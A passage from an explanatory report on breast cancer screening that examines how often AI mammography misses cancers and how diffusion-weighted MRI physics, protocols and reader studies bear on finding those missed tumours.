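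The readers rejected 63 percent of the AI's false alarms on large, harmless calcifications but only 21 percent of those on benign masses. At the cancer rate of ordinary screening, starting with the AI would have led to an estimated 208 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 168 when a person read first. Both rates are far higher than MASAI's, so the study is better evidence of how readers behave than of how a screening programme would perform.

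In the earlier experiment, radiologists did worse on mammograms where the AI had missed a cancer, which suggests a different danger, that radiologists may trust a clear result from the AI when it is wrong. Sánchez concludes that randomised trials support the benefit of AI in detection, while the evidence that wrong advice makes readers less accurate comes from smaller or weaker studies. Even if AI improves detection on average in a trial, radiologists could still miss some women's cancers because the AI gave a low score.

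The effect of an AI miss depends on how many people also read the mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which AI and two radiologists read the same mammograms. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95 percent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

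A screening centre in Stockholm has used one radiologist plus AI since June 2023. Its researchers propose letting the AI alone read mammograms that score below 2 out of 100, about 17 percent of the total, according to ESR. None of the 158 cancers they counted among 25,172 women scored below 3.95. But the women attended between January and August 2025, too recently for most interval cancers to have appeared, so we can't yet call the proposal safe.

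*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a study published in March 2026 in which radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms and the AI cleared the rest. The cancer detection rate rose by 15 percent and the recall rate by nearly as much. If the AI missed a cancer in a mammogram it cleared, no radiologist could catch it at that screening.

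## How diffusion-weighted MRI shows a tumour without contrast

The radiologists in Kim's study used diffusion-weighted MRI (DWI) to look for the cancers that AI had missed. DWI images depend on the movement of water rather than the absorption of X-rays, so they can show a tumour that dense tissue hides on a mammogram.

### How moving water darkens the image

An MRI scanner picks up radio signals from hydrogen nuclei, most of which are in water or fat. A radio pulse makes the magnetism of these nuclei rotate at a speed proportional to the strength of the surrounding magnetic field. Their signals add up while the nuclei rotate in step, but partly cancel when they fall out of step, which makes the image darker.

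DWI uses a pair of magnetic gradient pulses, which Iima and Le Bihan (2023), in *The road to breast cancer screening with diffusion MRI*, describe as the basis of the method. A gradient makes the field slightly stronger at one end of the breast than at the other. The scan then runs as follows:

1. A radio pulse starts the nuclei rotating in step.
2. The first gradient pulse speeds up nuclei at the strong end and slows those at the weak end, so each nucleus gains or loses an angle that depends on its position.
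3. For a few hundredths of a second, water molecules move about at random.
4. A second radio pulse reverses all the angles, and a second gradient pulse, identical to the first, adds each nucleus's angle again. If a nucleus has not moved, the two angles cancel exactly.
5. If a nucleus has moved, its second angle differs from its first and an error remains. The errors vary at random among the molecules in each small block of tissue, so the block loses signal.

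The apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC) measures how freely the water moves. In a time t, a molecule typically travels √(2 × ADC × t) along the gradient. A realistic ADC for normal breast tissue is 1.79 × 10⁻³ square millimetres per second, which gives a distance of about 13 thousandths of a millimetre in 50 milliseconds. A realistic ADC for a tumour is 1.31 × 10⁻³ square millimetres per second, which gives about 11 thousandths of a millimetre in the same time. These distances are roughly the size of a cell, so DWI can reflect tissue structure far too small for the image itself to show.

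In most cancers the cells are tightly packed. Water runs into more cell membranes and has less open space to cross, so it stays closer to where it started and keeps more of its signal. Besides cell density, the ADC reflects blood flow in the smallest vessels and water that clings to large molecules, as Baltzer, Mann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Diffusion-weighted imaging of the breast*, a consensus statement from a working group of the European Society of Breast Imaging (EUSOBI).

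### The b-value and a worked example

The b-value expresses the strength of the diffusion weighting. For a pair of rectangular gradient pulses,

b = γ²G²δ²(Δ − δ/3)

where γ is a constant for hydrogen, G is the strength of the gradient, δ is the length of each pulse and Δ is the time from the start of one pulse to the start of the other. A gradient of 30 millitesla per metre, with 20-millisecond pulses that start 40 milliseconds apart, gives a b-value of about 860 seconds per square millimetre. Stronger, longer or more widely spaced pulses raise it.

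The remaining signal is

S(b) = S(0) × e^(−b × ADC)

where S(0) is the signal without diffusion weighting. The table applies this to the tumour and the normal tissue above, on the assumption that they are equally bright at first.

| b-value | Signal left in tumour | Signal left in normal tissue | Tumour divided by normal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0 points |
| 800 | 35% | 24% | 1.5 | 11 points |
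| 1,200 | 21% | 12% | 1.8 | 9 points |
| 1,500 | 14% | 7% | 2.1 | 7 points |

As the b-value rises, the tumour becomes brighter relative to its surroundings, but the signals from both fall while the random noise in the image stays about the same. The difference between them is largest near a b-value of 650 and then shrinks. Baltzer and colleagues settled on 800 as a compromise between contrast and noise.

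To calculate the ADC, a computer needs two images with different b-values:

ADC = ln(S_low / S_high) / (b_high − b_low)

For the tumour in the table, this is ln(100 / 35.06) / 800, or 1.31 × 10⁻³. The computer repeats the calculation for every point and displays the results as an ADC map. A typical cancer is bright on the image at a b-value of 800 and dark on the ADC map.

In patients, tumours and normal tissue are seldom equally bright before diffusion weighting. *Breast MRI Study Reveals 29 Percent Reduction in Scan Time* (Hall, 2026) gives figures for 146 women with breast cancer at a hospital in Busan, South Korea. With the newer of two scanning methods, lesion contrast, which usually means the tumour's signal divided by that of normal tissue, rose from 2.77 at a b-value of 800 to 3.99 at 1,500. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 4.44 to 3.77, the same trade-off as in the worked example.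 But the average ADCs alone, 0.97 for tumours and 1.48 for normal tissue, would produce contrasts of only 1.5 and 2.1, so the tumours must have been nearly twice as bright as normal tissue before any diffusion weighting.

The exponential formula is also an approximation, because it treats each block of tissue as one uniform fluid. *Advanced breast diffusion-weighted imaging* (Honda, Sigmund and colleagues, 2024) reports that at b-values above 1,000, the signal from real tissue falls noticeably more slowly than the formula predicts. At very low b-values, the signal falls faster than predicted because blood moves through capillaries. Two hospitals that use different b-values will therefore calculate different ADCs for the same tumour.

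More complex models account for these effects but need more images and a longer scan. Honda and colleagues surveyed 1,287 radiologists and found little clinical use of these models, although only 25 replied.

### Small tumours and distorted images

DWI has coarse resolution. The EUSOBI group accepts voxels, or blocks of tissue, of up to 2 by 2 by 4 millimetres (16 cubic millimetres). A round tumour 4 millimetres across has the volume of only about two such voxels and will rarely line up with their edges.

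A voxel that contains both tumour and normal tissue shows the average of their signals. If the tumour in the worked example fills half the voxel, 29 percent of the signal remains at a b-value of 800, and the calculated ADC is 1.53 instead of 1.31. The tumour looks fainter and more like harmless tissue. Baltzer and colleagues consider lesions of 6 millimetres or more measurable, with caution for the smaller ones, and Iima and Le Bihan warn that lesions under 2 millimetres may be undetectable. Lunit's program also missed small tumours most often on mammograms.

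Averaging also blurs outlines. In *Conspicuity of breast lesions at different b values on diffusion-weighted imaging*, most cancers appeared as bright areas with definite edges, and the images could not show the spikes that make many cancers recognisable on other scans.

Another problem is that the fast scan distorts the image. In the usual method, single-shot echo-planar imaging, the scanner records a whole slice after one radio pulse, which takes 50 to 100 milliseconds according to *Clinical Evaluation of a Combined Deep Learning–Reconstructed Readout-Segmented Echo-Planar Imaging* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026). This speed limits the effect of breathing and other movements, which are far larger than the movement of water molecules. But the scanner works out positions from the rotation speed of the nuclei, so any unevenness in the magnetic field puts tissue in the wrong place on the image.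 These errors build up during the long recording after a single pulse.

The images are most distorted at the front of the breast, where tissue meets air. The diffusion gradients distort them further by inducing electric currents in the scanner's metal parts, especially at high b-values. If the images at b-values of 0 and 800 do not line up, the computer compares the tumour in one with neighbouring tissue in the other, and the ADC around a small tumour will be wrong.

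### Fat and noise

Fat molecules are large and hardly diffuse, so fat keeps nearly all its signal at high b-values. The scanner has to suppress that signal first. If suppression is incomplete and fat contributes 10 percent of the starting signal from a voxel of otherwise normal tissue, the ADC comes out at 1.44 instead of 1.79, which makes healthy tissue look more like a tumour. The hydrogen nuclei in fat also rotate at a slightly different speed from those in water, so echo-planar images show fat in the wrong place, sometimes as a ghost across the breast.

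Unlike mammography, DWI works better in dense breasts, possibly because they contain less fat. *Standardization and advancements efforts in breast diffusion-weighted imaging* (Iima, Honda et al., 2024) cites research in which image quality improved with breast density.

Noise can also lower the measured ADC. The scanner records the size of a signal, which cannot be negative, so a faint signal levels off at a noise floor above zero. Baltzer and colleagues illustrate the effect with three hypothetical tissues whose true ADCs are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Noise lowers the measured values to 0.60, 1.22 and 1.08. The tissue with the freest water appears to have slower diffusion than the middle one because its signal was weaker to begin with. Repeating the scan and averaging the images reduces the noise but takes longer.

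### Cancers that look benign and benign tissue that looks bright

Even a technically perfect scan would not separate every cancer from every benign lesion, because their ADC values overlap. Iima and colleagues give typical ADC ranges of 0.8 to 1.3 for cancers, 1.2 to 2.0 for benign lesions and 1.7 to 2.0 for normal tissue. Proposed cut-offs between cancers and benign lesions range from 1.0 to 1.6. The tumour in the worked example has an ADC of 1.31, so it would count as suspicious with a cut-off of 1.5 but as benign with a cut-off of 1.3.

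In a trial by the US research group ECOG-ACRIN, an ADC cut-off of 1.53 could have avoided 20.9 percent of unnecessary biopsies without missing a cancer. In a later validation study, also cited by Iima and colleagues, an ADC cut-off avoided up to 16 percent of biopsies but was less sensitive for some early cancers, including DCIS.

Some cancers have high ADCs because their water moves freely. These include mucinous cancers, which contain pools of mucus, and some triple-negative cancers, which have large areas of dead tissue where the cell membranes have broken down. Other cancers contain so much fibrous tissue and so little water that they are dark at every b-value. Baltzer and colleagues include some invasive lobular cancers in this group. The ADC of these dark cancers may be low, as expected for a cancer, but only because there is too little signal to measure, and a radiologist may see nothing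 on the diffusion-weighted images that would prompt a measurement.

*An Unenhanced Breast MRI Protocol Based on Diffusion-Weighted Imaging* describes a woman with a small, smooth mass that was bright on DWI but not discernible on the ADC map. The mass was also bright on a T2-weighted image, which makes watery tissue stand out, and the reader judged it benign. She later had a preventive mastectomy, and pathologists found that the mass was a grade 3 invasive cancer.

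Benign tissue can also be bright on DWI because the images are partly T2-weighted, an effect called T2 shine-through. A benign lesion with an ADC of 1.65 that starts out twice as bright as the tumour in the worked example has a signal of 53 at a b-value of 800, compared with 35 for the tumour. Cysts and some fibroadenomas (common benign lumps) behave this way. Iima and colleagues show a fibroadenoma that was bright on DWI and had an ADC of about 1.65, next to a cancer with an ADC of 0.77. The ADC map resolves most such cases, so the EUSOBI group tells radiologists to read it together with the original images.

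### Comparison with contrast-enhanced MRI

Contrast-enhanced MRI detects tumours by their blood supply. Staff inject a gadolinium agent into a vein, and the scanner takes images over the following minutes. Growing tumours form new, leaky blood vessels, so the agent quickly seeps into the tumour tissue and makes it look bright. Iima and Le Bihan explain that many cancers brighten early and then fade, whereas benign lesions and normal tissue usually brighten later and less.

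A conventional breast MRI takes 30 to 35 minutes on average and an abbreviated one as little as 10, according to RSNA. A DWI scan typically takes two to four minutes, but that covers only one set of images, and radiologists usually want others to read alongside it. In a German study of a contrast-free protocol built around DWI, RSNA reported a total of just under seven minutes. A contrast-free exam may therefore be only a few minutes shorter than an abbreviated contrast scan, and with either method staff need time to position the woman face down with her breasts in the receiving coil.

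Avoiding the injection has clearer benefits. Some women have had a reaction to a gadolinium agent, and in people with severe kidney disease these agents can cause nephrogenic systemic fibrosis, a rare hardening of the skin and organs. The fibrosis has almost disappeared since doctors began checking kidney function and stopped giving double and triple doses. Of 639 biopsy-confirmed cases in a review that Iima and Le Bihan cite, doctors found only seven after 2008.

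The remaining concern is that traces of gadolinium stay in the brain and other tissues after repeated injections. This hardly matters for a patient who needs a single scan before surgery, but a woman screened with MRI every year could receive dozens of doses. *Image quality of DWI at breast MRI* calls this a "perceived risk", which is fair because there is stronger evidence for the deposits than for any harm from them.

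Contrast-enhanced images have finer resolution than diffusion-weighted images (DWI) and show a tumour's shape and edges better. In *Comparison of Fused Diffusion-Weighted Imaging Using Unenhanced MRI and Abbreviated Post-Contrast-Enhanced MRI*, the two methods detected similar numbers of lesions in breast cancer patients, but the lesions stood out less on DWI. Across the studies that Iima and colleagues cite, DWI alone had somewhat lower sensitivity than contrast-enhanced MRI and about the same specificity.

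In 2019 the EUSOBI group recommended DWI mainly as an addition to contrast-enhanced MRI. It advised radiologists to rely on DWI for detection only when a contrast scan was unavailable or unsuitable. When a woman has both scans, the group preferred that DWI be done first, because gadolinium in the tissue can lower the measured ADC.

### How far hospitals use the same protocol

The EUSOBI group drew its members from 25 sites in 16 countries, and even these specialists scanned in substantially different ways. They agreed on a minimum that includes:

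- a magnet of at least 1.5 tesla and a dedicated breast coil
- fat suppression, preferably by a method called SPAIR
- images at two b-values or more
- an ADC map

Other groups have issued similar recommendations but differ on b-values. They include the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA), an RSNA initiative, and the Diffusion-Weighted Imaging Screening Trial (DWIST), a Korean study at several hospitals.

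| Group | Recommended b-values |
|---|---|
| EUSOBI | 0 (at most 50) and 800 |
| QIBA | 0 to 50, about 100, and 600 to 800 |
| DWIST | 800 to characterise a lesion, 1,500 to detect one |

DWIST's higher b-value suits screening because the reader first has to notice a tumour and needs a dark background to do so. A b-value of 800 leaves more signal for measuring the ADC.

*New lens on breast health* (2025) suggests that the best b-value also depends on the type of lesion. The researchers calculated synthetic images at b-values of up to 5,000 from scans of 68 suspicious lesions. For distinct masses, the high values offered no advantage over an ordinary ADC map. For lesions without a distinct mass, a synthetic b-value of 4,000 separated cancers from benign lesions best, with an AUC of 0.87. The sample was small, and synthetic images apply the exponential formula well beyond the range where it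 holds. They can make a difference easier to see, but they add no new measurements of the tissue.

Radiologists' practice is fairly close to the recommendations, at least among those who answer surveys. For *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging*, Lo Gullo, Sevilimedu and colleagues received replies from 275 of 1,411 members. Of these, 81 percent used DWI routinely, and about half of those who described their protocol acquired exactly two b-values. Three-quarters mentioned slowed diffusion in their reports, but fewer gave the ADC.

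Measurements can differ even under a shared protocol. Choi and colleagues scanned a phantom, a test object with vials of known ADC, and their results differed from the reference values by 2 to 12 percent. At an ADC of 1.3, an error of 12 percent is about 0.16, enough to move a tumour across a cut-off.

### Multi-shot scans and deep-learning reconstruction

Researchers are trying to reduce distortion and noise without making the scan much longer. Multi-shot imaging divides the recording of each slice among several radio pulses. Each recording is shorter, so position errors have less time to build up and the scanner can resolve finer detail. But the scan takes longer, and the woman may move between shots.

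Deep-learning reconstruction can save some of that time. In the version Choi and colleagues tested, a neural network turns the scanner's raw data into an image in 17 rounds. It removes patterns it has learned to treat as noise and checks the result against the raw data. Unlike Lunit's program, it does not look for cancer.

Choi and colleagues gave 80 breast cancer patients two multi-shot scans in the same session, one conventional and one with deep-learning reconstruction and a new form of fat suppression. At a b-value of 800, the new protocol raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 5.28 to 5.79, and two radiologists who did not know which scan they were viewing rated its fat suppression as more even. The tumours' ADCs were about the same with both protocols.

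The new protocol did not make the tumours easier to see. The radiologists scored their visibility at 2.81 out of 3 with the new protocol and 2.84 with the old one. There was little room for improvement, since the researchers had excluded eight patients without a clearly visible cancer on MRI, who would have been a harder test of the method. The researchers also could not separate the effect of the neural network from that of the new fat suppression. Two of them worked for Siemens Healthineers, which made the scanner and the reconstruction software.

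The gains were larger in the Busan study. Deep-learning reconstruction with an adjusted multi-shot protocol raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 3.59 to 4.44 at a b-value of 800 and shortened the scan from 7.52 to 5.36 minutes, Hall reports. That is still longer than an ordinary DWI scan. Tumour ADCs were slightly lower with the new method in the main group of patients, but there was no consistent difference in a smaller validation group. The researchers did not test whether radiologists found more cancers or raised fewer false alarms.

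Deep-learning reconstruction saves less time when the conventional scan is already fast. In *Advancing breast cancer diagnosis*, it let the researchers average four repeats of each image instead of six, which cut the scan from 2 minutes 28 seconds to 2 minutes. Their slices were 5 millimetres thick, more than the EUSOBI group's maximum of 4 millimetres, so the shorter scan did not make small tumours easier to find.

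## How many of the missed cancers radiologists found on diffusion images

Of the 127 cancers that the AI missed in Kim's study, one radiologist found 83.5 percent on DWI and the other found 79.5 percent, EMJ reports, which is 106 and 101 cancers. Adding the 287 that the AI detected brings the total to about 95 percent of the 414 cancers with the first radiologist and about 94 percent with the second. Both figures would probably be lower in ordinary use, because every woman in the study had cancer and false alarms did not count against the radiologists.

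### How the radiologists read the scans

The two radiologists independently read only the diffusion-weighted images from each MRI. They used a confidence scale to judge whether the images suggested cancer, so ratings at or above some cut-off counted as positive. Neither EMJ nor ReachMD gives the cut-off, which affects the result just as the threshold on the AI's score does.

In an invented example, a radiologist rates the 127 missed cancers from 1 (certainly no cancer) to 5 (certainly cancer).

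| Rating | Cancers with this rating | Cancers found if this is the lowest positive rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 70 (55.1%) |
| 4 | 20 | 90 (70.9%) |
| 3 | 16 | 106 (83.5%) |
| 2 | 11 | 117 (92.1%) |
| 1 | 10 | 127 (100%) |

The same ratings could give a result of 71, 83 or 92 percent, depending on the cut-off.

The radiologists probably read the scans of all 414 women, because ReachMD writes that they reviewed DWI both for cancers the AI had detected and for those it had missed. A commenter in Liquidity's Hacker News thread, who had seen only summaries of the paper, thought the radiologists had read only the scans of missed cancers. A mixed set would be the better design, since the radiologists could not assume that a particular scan showed a cancer the AI had missed.

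It is less clear what the DWI readers knew about the women. The commenter who called the radiologists unblinded was referring to the grading of how visible each cancer was, a separate task from reading DWI. Even if nobody told the DWI readers that every woman had cancer, they would probably have noticed after a few dozen scans.

A radiologist who knows that a woman has cancer only has to decide which bright spot is most likely to be the tumour, and may accept a faint spot that would not justify recalling a woman from screening. The scans may also have contained clues to the tumour's location, because many women have a needle biopsy before the MRI used to plan surgery, and bleeding or a metal marker left by the biopsy can show where the tumour is.

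EMJ describes a location rule for the AI but none for the radiologists. If the radiologists only had to say whether a scan suggested cancer, one who mistook a harmless bright spot elsewhere in the breast for cancer could have been credited with a detection.

The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 77 to 90 percent for the first radiologist and 73 to 87 percent for the second, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

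### How far the two radiologists agreed

EMJ reports "substantial agreement" between the readers. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two readers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and "substantial" conventionally means 0.61 to 0.80.

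Two readers who call 83.5 and 79.5 percent of cases positive would agree on 69.8 percent of them by chance. If the researchers calculated kappa from yes-or-no decisions on the 127 missed cancers, a value in the substantial range means that the radiologists disagreed on 9 to 15 of them. At least one radiologist would then have found 108 to 111 of the cancers, two to five more than the 106 the first reader found alone, and both would have missed the other 16 to 19.

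Two readers in a study at one hospital are too few to establish that the method is reliable and reproducible, although EMJ takes their agreement as a sign that it is. Their agreement also does not show that they were right, since two people who both expect to find cancer will often agree that they see it.

### Small tumours and tumours invisible on the mammogram

DWI worked best for tumours larger than one centimetre and for those invisible on the mammogram. It did less well for smaller tumours, which cover only a few of its coarse voxels. EMJ gives no percentages for these groups.

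The result for invisible tumours matters most, because better mammography software would probably find few of the 59 occult cancers that the AI missed.

A high detection rate for the 59 occult cancers implies a lower one for the 68 visible ones. In a hypothetical split, if the first radiologist found 54 of the occult cancers (92 percent), the remaining 52 detections would be only 76 percent of the visible ones. A difference in that direction is plausible because some of the visible cancers may have been DCIS that showed on the mammogram as specks of calcium, and DWI may show little of these if the abnormal cells are spread thinly along the ducts.

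### What the AI and DWI found together

The combined figures count a cancer as found if the AI detected it on the mammogram or the radiologist found it on DWI.

| | AI and first radiologist | AI and second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Detected by the AI | 287 | 287 |
| Missed by the AI, found on DWI | 106 | 101 |
| Found by one or the other | 393 (94.9%) | 388 (93.7%) |
| Missed by both | 21 (5.1%) | 26 (6.3%) |

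The same calculation as a formula is

combined sensitivity = s + (1 − s) × d

where s is the AI's sensitivity and d is the share of the AI's misses that DWI finds. For the first radiologist, this is 0.693 + 0.307 × 0.835, or 0.949.

A high combined sensitivity is not impressive on its own because, under the formula, adding a second test can never lower it, however bad that test is. Tossing a coin for each of the 127 women would "find" about half of the missed cancers and raise the combined sensitivity to about 85 percent, but it would also flag about half of all healthy women if used on them. DWI found many more than half of the missed cancers, but the number of false alarms it would cause is unknown.

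ReachMD calls the 83.5 percent a "clear quantitative signal" of improved sensitivity when DWI is added to AI mammography. The study's design guaranteed some improvement. Studies that include breasts without cancer are needed to measure how large the improvement would be when readers do not expect cancer, and how many false alarms DWI would add.

### Readers who also saw breasts without cancer

An early study of this kind had a much less favourable result. In *Performance of DWI as a rapid unenhanced technique* (2016), McDonald and colleagues tested DWI in women with dense breasts and an elevated risk of breast cancer. They looked for cancers that mammograms did not show, much like the 59 occult cancers in Kim's study. DWI had a sensitivity of 45 percent and a specificity of 91 percent.

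By that measure, DWI found 45 percent of cancers and raised false alarms for 9 percent of cases without cancer, while a coin toss would flag 50 percent of both groups. If the radiologists in Kim's study had found only 45 percent of the cancers the AI missed, the combined sensitivity would have been 83 percent. Scanners and protocols have improved since 2016, so the 45 percent figure may be too low for current DWI.

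Newer studies have had better results. In *Unenhanced Breast MRI With Diffusion-Weighted Imaging for Breast Cancer Detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a team led by Yeon Soo Kim of Seoul National University Hospital had 16 breast radiologists read the scans of 48 women without symptoms. Of the women's 96 breasts, 35 contained cancer, 24 contained something benign and 37 were normal. The radiologists judged each breast separately, using DWI with b-values up to 1,200, ADC maps and a T1-weighted scan, which shows anatomy in more detail.

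Before any special training, the readers' average sensitivity was 70.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 59.4 to 79.9) and their average specificity was 90.8 percent. A typical reader found about 25 of the 35 cancers and raised about six false alarms among the 61 other breasts. Both radiologists in Kim's study had higher sensitivity than this, even though they read only DWI and their sensitivity was measured on cancers that the AI had missed.

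The specificity allows a rough estimate of how many false alarms the combination would cause. In the Seoul screening trial, the AI cleared 94.3 percent of women without cancer. A healthy woman avoids a false alarm only if both tests clear her. If the two tests' errors were independent, the combined specificity would be 0.943 × 0.908, or 85.6 percent. About 14 percent of healthy women would then get a false alarm from at least one test, compared with about 6 percent from the AI alone. This estimate treats the specificity per breast as if it were per woman, although a woman with two breasts has two chances of a false alarm.

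A larger study found fewer false alarms. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *High-resolution diffusion-weighted MRI plus mammography for detecting clinically occult breast cancers*, examined 544 breasts of 281 women with dense breasts and no symptoms. Of these women, 214 were having MRI before breast cancer surgery and 67 as supplemental screening. Three radiologists read every examination. Cancer was present in 230 breasts, so the readers could not assume that any particular breast had it.

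DWI found 77.0 percent of the cancers, and mammography found 57.9 percent. Contrast-enhanced MRI was more sensitive than DWI, but adding mammography to each almost closed the gap. DWI with mammography had a sensitivity of 88.6 percent and a specificity of 97.1 percent, compared with 90.9 and 96.2 percent for contrast-enhanced MRI with mammography. Neither difference was statistically significant.

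Mammography found about 133 of the 230 cancers and missed 97. If a cancer counted as found when either test showed it, adding DWI brought the total to about 204. DWI therefore found 71 of the 97 misses, or 73 percent, compared with 83.5 and 79.5 percent in Kim's study. Adding contrast-enhanced MRI instead would have found about 78 percent of the 97. If DWI had found 73 percent of the missed cancers in Kim's study, the combined sensitivity there would have been about 92 percent.

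The comparison is imperfect because radiologists, not an AI, read these mammograms, and because the cancers may have differed in size and type. It still suggests that the figures in Kim's study are only somewhat high.

*Performance of high-resolution diffusion-weighted magnetic resonance imaging* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) used a design closer to Kim's and included only women with cancer. All 303 had an early cancer that screening had detected. Sixty had DCIS alone, 36 had DCIS with a tiny invasive part, and 207 had an invasive tumour smaller than 2 centimetres. Three radiologists found 54.8 percent of the cancers on mammography, 71.0 percent on ultrasound, 81.5 percent on DWI and 87.1 percent on contrast-enhanced MRI.

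The 81.5 percent falls between the results of Kim's two radiologists but has the same weakness, because readers who expected cancer could not be wrong to report one. Lesion size and cancer type again affected whether the radiologists found a tumour on DWI, as did its ADC and how far it stood out from the noise in the image. The three readers agreed less than EMJ's description suggests Kim's readers did, with kappa values from 0.52 to 0.65 across the tests.

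### Results from screening

A better test is to scan women before anyone knows who has cancer, as the Korean trial DWIST does in women at high risk of breast cancer. Its main aim is to compare the sensitivity of mammography, ultrasound, DWI and contrast-enhanced MRI, according to its trial registry entry, Seoul National University's *Breast Cancer Screening With Diffusion-weighted MRI in Women at High Risk*. DWIST is the type of prospective, multi-hospital study that Kim and colleagues called for, although it does not use AI to select women for DWI.

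Hee Jung Shin of Asan Medical Center in Seoul prepared results from the trial's first year for a radiology conference in November 2023. AuntMinnie's *DWI-MRI shows success as supplemental breast imaging tool* gives percentages for 1,046 women. These percentages are consistent with 39 cancers, 28 invasive and 11 in situ, so the counts can be calculated.

| Test | Invasive cancers found | In situ cancers found | All cancers found |
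|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 15 of 28 | 2 of 11 | 17 of 39 (43.6%) |
| Ultrasound | 19 of 28 | 4 of 11 | 23 of 39 (59.0%) |
| DWI | 23 of 28 | 6 of 11 | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |
| Mammography and DWI | 24 of 28 | 7 of 11 | 31 of 39 (79.5%) |
| Contrast-enhanced MRI | 26 of 28 | 10 of 11 | 36 of 39 (92.3%) |

DWI found 12 more cancers than mammography and six more than ultrasound, but seven fewer than contrast-enhanced MRI. Four of those seven were in situ. DWI and mammography together still found five fewer cancers than contrast-enhanced MRI alone, whereas in the study of dense breasts the combination found nearly as many.

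Mammography missed 22 cancers in the trial, and DWI found 14 of them, or 64 percent. This is the best available comparison for Kim's 83.5 and 79.5 percent, because nobody in the trial knew in advance which women had cancer. With so few cases, the confidence interval runs from about 43 to 80 percent. If DWI found 64 percent of the cancers the AI missed in Kim's study, AI and DWI together would detect about 89 percent of the cancers.

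Differences between the cancers could explain part of the gap. Women who attend screening regularly tend to have smaller tumours, and 28 percent of the cancers in the trial were in situ, the type on which DWI did worst. A high-risk group may also include many younger women with dense breasts, which would help explain why mammography missed more than half of the cancers.

AuntMinnie reports no specificity for any of the tests, so the first-year results don't show how many false alarms DWI caused. The registry lists the trial's status as "unknown", which means its organisers have not kept the entry up to date. A second Korean study, Seoul National University's *Diffusion-Weighted MRI for Breast Cancer Screening in Women With a Personal History*, is listed as suspended.

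Shin also worked on the study of dense breasts and the study of 303 early cancers. Much of the evidence for DWI therefore comes from overlapping groups of specialists, who may read these images better than radiologists elsewhere.

A clinic in Shizuoka, Japan, already uses DWI to screen women who choose the examination and pay for it themselves. In *Diffusion-Weighted Whole-Body Imaging with Background Body Signal Suppression*, Harada, Takahara and colleagues (2026) reviewed 506 examinations from 2021 to 2023 in women who had not reported a lump. Takahara helped develop this form of DWI and devised the clinic's practice of scanning women in a gown, without exposing or compressing their breasts.

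The scan takes about 11 minutes and includes T1- and T2-weighted images as well as DWI. Two radiologists, with 34 and 13 years of experience, look for areas at least 5 millimetres across that are bright at a b-value of 1,500. They then check each area's shape and ADC, treating an ADC below 1.0 as a sign of cancer, and settle disagreements by discussion.

Of 360 women having their first such examination, the radiologists referred 22 (6.1 percent) for further tests. Eighteen completed the tests at the cancer hospital, where doctors found that six had cancer and 12 did not. The outcome for the other four is unknown. False alarms therefore affected 12 to 16 of the 360 women (3.3 to 4.4 percent), compared with 9 percent in the two reader studies.

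The clinic's results cannot show how many cancers DWI missed, because nobody systematically followed the women whom the radiologists cleared. The researchers know of one miss. The radiologists found a 17-millimetre invasive cancer in one of a woman's breasts but mistook a 9-millimetre DCIS in the other for a cyst. The DCIS had a low ADC, but it was smooth and bright on the T2-weighted image, as cysts usually are. Doctors found the DCIS only because they were examining her for the invasive cancer.

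This case fits EMJ's report that DWI did worse on tumours under 10 millimetres. The smallest cancer that the clinic found and doctors could measure as a mass was 10 millimetres across.

The radiologists found no cancers in 146 repeat examinations, but that is weak evidence about how DWI performs over time. Harada and colleagues calculated that even if such examinations normally revealed 5.8 cancers per 1,000, there would be a 43 percent chance of finding none in 146. The women were also unusual, in that more than a third of the examinations were of women who had never had a mammogram. Few of them resemble the women in Kim's study, whose mammograms an AI had already read.

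### Whether training or AI helps radiologists read DWI

Many radiologists use DWI only alongside contrast-enhanced images and have little practice searching for cancer on it alone. Yeon Soo Kim's team tested whether a two-hour training session would help. The 16 radiologists read scans of the 96 breasts, attended the session, and read the same scans again five months later, when they were less likely to remember individual cases. The researchers counted a breast as positive if a lesion met at least two criteria for suspicion.

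| Average of 16 radiologists | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.7% | 69.8% |
| Specificity | 90.8% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy | 83.5% | 85.9% |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Training cut false alarms from about six to three per reader and made the radiologists agree more often, but it did not help them find more cancers. With the higher specificity, the estimated share of healthy women who get a false alarm from the AI and DWI together would fall from about 14 to 10 percent.

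All 16 radiologists took the course, so the study had no untrained group for comparison. Some of the improvement could have come from seeing the scans a second time or from other experience over the five months. Sensitivity may have stayed the same because some of the cancers were too faint on DWI for anyone to recognise. If so, improving the images would help more than training the radiologists further.

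Longer experience may help radiologists more than two hours of teaching. In *An Unenhanced Breast MRI Protocol Based on Diffusion-Weighted Imaging*, a single-centre study of high-risk women, DWI with T2-weighted images had good sensitivity and high specificity, particularly for an expert reader. Two radiologists in a research study may therefore get better results than those at a typical hospital.

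Software could also support the radiologist who reads the MRI. *Including AI in diffusion-weighted breast MRI has potential to increase reader confidence* (Bounias et al., 2025) describes an AI-CAD system for DWI, developed using 824 examinations from 2017 to 2020 and evaluated on 235 from the first half of 2021. Three readers classified the scans with or without the system on a scale similar to BI-RADS, and the researchers checked the results against tissue samples.

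They concluded that the system could make readers more confident and reduce their workload. Neither benefit means finding more cancers, and extra confidence is harmful when the AI is wrong, as the experiments with mammograms showed. The system might still be useful in screening, where, unlike in Kim's study, a radiologist would have to look through hundreds of normal DWI scans for every few cancers. Software that sorted out the clearly normal scans could save much of that time, provided it did not also clear those with the small, faint tumours that radiologists already tend to miss.

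## What it would take to add MRI after a negative AI reading

### Scanning every woman the AI clears

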